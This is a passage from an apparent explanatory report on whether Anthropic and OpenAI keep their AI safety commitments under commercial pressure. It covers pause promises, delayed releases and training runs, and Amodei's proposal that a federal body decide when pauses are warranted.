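Critics object that none of these arrangements has been tested by a large commercial loss, and the history of Anthropic's policy supports them. Anthropic described the cost of the safeguards it introduced in 2025 as reasonable, but before the more expensive levels applied, it dropped its promise to pause. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so withholding a model responsible for a fifth of its sales for three months would cost more than $3 billion. Neither company is known to have accepted a loss of that size to follow its own rules.

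A longer wait before using new models for research could be even more expensive. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. The trustees, the evaluators and the waiting period would all be most useful when they threatened that plan.

The companies reply that they have already accepted delays for the sake of caution. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". Anthropic held back some launches because its filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable models, and it restricted its own staff's use of another model while it improved monitoring. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not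 slow down by itself. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had postponed a training run by at least six weeks.

OpenAI has the better example of a written rule changing what a company does. Its *Preparedness Framework* led it to slow Astra's development in August, but this was a mild test because customers had the model within a month.

Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not say what evidence would convince him of this, or name anyone else who could make that judgement for the company. For the industry as a whole, however, he has suggested that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted. He prefers pauses to limits on computing power because a company could shorten a pause by making its models safer.
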